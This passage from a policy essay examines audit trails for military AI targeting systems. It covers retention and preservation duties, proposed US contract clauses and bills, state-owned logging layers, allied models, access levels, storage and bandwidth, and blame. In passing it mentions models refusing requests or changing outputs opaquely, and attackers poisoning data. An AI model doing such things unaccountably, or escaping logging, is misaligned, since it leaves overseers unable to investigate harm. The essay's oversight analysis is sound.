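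| Retention | Every fielded version and its training history, for ten years after last use, even if the contract ends | A vendor that has lost the customer has little reason to keep old files |
| Preservation | An end to all deletion within 24 hours of a notice | Automatic clean-up may erase files before anyone reads the notice |
| Help with replay | A run of the archived version within 30 days, with an investigator present | Weights are useless without software that can run them |

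Keeping the trail for ten years is reasonable because Maven's part in the 2019 attack near Barisha became public only in 2026. The preservation notice has to reach every company that holds part of the trail, including subcontractors.

In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that addresses the subcontractor problem for language models that process government data. The contracting news service PubKGroup reports that the clause distinguishes developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, and requires notice of incidents within 72 hours. The duties would extend through the whole supply chain, even to companies outside the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. However, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*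 (2026) notes that the clause exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties. A company could well argue that its training history is a trade secret. The clause also wouldn't cover an image detector.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would make records good enough for an investigation a condition of deployment. It covers software that recommends targets and requires documentation of known limitations, but sets no retention period. Suppliers of frontier models would have 72 hours to report theft or tampering, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. The truck detector's developer would probably not have to make these reports, because the detector is unlikely to count as a frontier model. Even if it did, retraining that the developer approved isn't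 tampering, so the developer might not have reported the update that made the bus errors worse.

Other American proposals are less detailed about records. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a June draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill adds that contractors would have to justify restrictions on technical data. The committee's negotiated text may differ. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate October bill that would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

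Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that section 6602 of the annual defence bill directs intelligence agencies to write model contract terms on technical data rights but doesn't require the agencies to use them.

### Replaceable models under state control

A state could also hold more of the record itself. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes treating commercial models as replaceable parts inside software that the state owns. The models would deliver their analyses in a common format. That software would choose between models, apply limits, require human approval, and log the model version, prompts, triggered rules, human interventions and outcomes. The state would also decide when to accept an update or return to an earlier version.

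The paper responds to what it calls "audit asymmetry", where an operator can see a model only through the supplier's documents and interface. The operator may be unable to work out why the model refused a request or changed an output. The paper also suggests that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

This design would give the state custody of the configuration and the log, but the supplier would still hold the training history. Frequent replacement could make that history harder to get. An investigator studying a target that Claude helped to select in early 2026 might now need help from a company that is fighting the Pentagon in court. The duty to keep records therefore has to continue after the contract ends. The proposal is also only conceptual, so nobody knows what the extra layer would cost or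 how well it would work in combat.

### When the model belongs to an ally

A commander may have to act on a recommendation from a model that another country controls. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes such a case. A partner's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. A partner intelligence team has spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life, but the Australian commander has never met anyone on that team. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

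The commander asks the legal officer whether they are operating to the partner's standard or Australia's, improvises a question for the partner's intelligence staff, and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

To judge how far to trust a score of 0.94, the Australian commander would need the partner's test results and an estimate of how common real targets were.

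The article offers five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, score, model and data origin, and the commander acknowledges each.
- A flag marks models that come from a partner or have recently changed. It doesn't stop the strike, but it triggers more documentation and a review.
- A second person must approve some strikes, within a fixed maximum delay.
- The legal officer asks five set questions.
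- The unit keeps a record of the model, score, checks and flags for a set period.

The legal officer asks, among other things, whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on the evidence the Australians hold, independent of the AI. This question is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because the commander can answer it without inspecting the partner's model. Reading out the model's name would help an inquiry more than the commander, who can't tell from the name where the model was tested. The operator could add "tested in desert only" in a second or two.

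Allies can share records without sharing a model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* suggests compatible interfaces for provenance, limits, audit logs and human authorisation. With each recommendation, the partner could send Australia the model version, the conditions under which it was validated and a hash of the full log entry, and keep the entry itself. If the strike went wrong, Australia could request the entry and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

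The two governments should agree on this before deployment, since a partner facing embarrassment has little reason to agree afterwards. They should also agree on notice of model updates. The Cove proposes a new Article 36 review when the model behind a decision-support system changes, and Australia can't carry one out if it isn't told about the change.

### Secrecy and levels of access

An enemy who obtained the truck detector's file would learn that nobody had tested the detector at night and that a few parked buses could swamp the analysts with false alarms. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, warns that too much openness could also show attackers how to poison data or interfere with a system. These are good reasons to keep the file from the enemy, but not from an investigator with a security clearance.

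People also need different things from the record. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability" when using an AI system. That may be enough for a commander, but Marijan argues that an inquiry needs some explanation of the output to tell a malfunction from a human failure. Access could therefore work like this:

| Who | When | What they see |
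|---|---|---|
| Commander and analyst | Before approving a strike | Version, score, test conditions, known limitations |
| Investigator | After an incident | Everything, at all four holders |
| Legislators | Regularly, and after serious incidents | Error rates by condition, waivers and findings, partly in secret |
| Public, including victims' families | After a fixed delay | Whether software proposed the target, whether anyone had tested it for those conditions, and what has changed since |

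American law already combines two of these levels. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon's notices to Congress about autonomous-weapon waivers are unclassified but can have a classified annex. Toh and Ayoub want agencies to publish unclassified summaries of high-impact AI systems.

A summary of the bus strike might read: "Software wrongly identified the bus as a military truck. Nobody had tested it in snow. The unit had waived a second check. We have withdrawn this version." The families would learn the main facts, and an enemy would learn nothing about the sensors, threshold or error rates. The summary would reveal one weakness, so the army could reasonably wait to release it until it had replaced the detector everywhere. The objection holds for technical details and for weaknesses in systems still in use, but it is a poor reason for refusing to disclose, years later, whether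 AI was involved at all.

Marijan thinks extensive outside audits are unlikely. Inspectors with security clearance from outside the chain of command are a more realistic aim, and they should also have a say in what stays secret. Otherwise, the people who may be at fault will decide when the public can read about what happened. The reported plan to hold back the Minab findings until after an election is a reason to take this risk seriously.

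### Speed, storage and bandwidth

Software can write a log entry in milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from procedures that need a person's attention. If the Australian operator takes ten seconds to read out the details, a ninth of the 90-second window is gone. This seems acceptable for a planned strike, but it could lead to deaths when a missile is approaching. For emergencies, commanders can approve a system in advance for stated conditions and let it log automatically. They can also do much of the checking at the start of a shift, including whether anyone has tested the model for that night's weather. The objection therefore applies most strongly to extra human steps in an emergency and only weakly to automatic logging.

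Video takes up most of the storage. If each log entry is one kilobyte and the detector writes 30 a second, a full day of entries takes 2.6 gigabytes, while a day of video at five megabits a second takes 54. Keeping that video for 30 days would need about 1.6 terabytes per drone. To save space, the unit could keep a ten-second clip of every flagged vehicle for longer and delete most of the rest. Clips of the 108 flags on the supply road would take less than 0.7 gigabytes. The unit should also keep a random sample of the other video so that reviewers can look for trucks the detector missed.

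Bandwidth at the front is scarce. The log alone would need 240 kilobits a second, which a poor radio link may not carry, and transmitting can reveal a unit's position. A drone that runs the detector on board could instead send only the latest 32-byte hash when it is safe, and upload the entries after landing. It could encrypt them with a public key while the private key stays at headquarters, so an enemy who captured the drone couldn't read them.

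If the drone never returns, the hash will prove only that a log existed. Sending the entries for flagged vehicles first would limit the loss, but wartime records will inevitably have some gaps.

### Fear of blame

Analysts may fear that investigators will use a detailed log against them. They might stop writing down doubts, or settle difficult cases by phone. But the log can also protect them. In the truck case, the logged display settings prove that the analyst never saw the words "desert, daylight". Without that record, an inquiry might blame the last person to approve the flag.

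But the protection is uneven, because software can time an analyst's clicks to the second, while the developers' failure to sort their results by vehicle type left no entry. To be fair to the analyst, the trail also needs dated entries showing who released the model, who read the test report and which senior officer asked for more targets.

Armies can also investigate what went wrong separately from who should be punished. After a serious crash, the US Air Force can run a safety investigation and a separate legal one, and it restricts the use of what witnesses tell the safety investigators in confidence. The Senate committee's June draft would create a repository of AI failures and near misses. The repository would depend on people reporting their own mistakes, which they would probably do more readily with similar protection.

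That protection should cover what people tell safety investigators, but not the logs. An officer who knowingly ignored a warning may then face punishment because of the record, so the objection is partly correct. But a state with a duty to investigate war crimes can't promise its soldiers that no evidence will exist.
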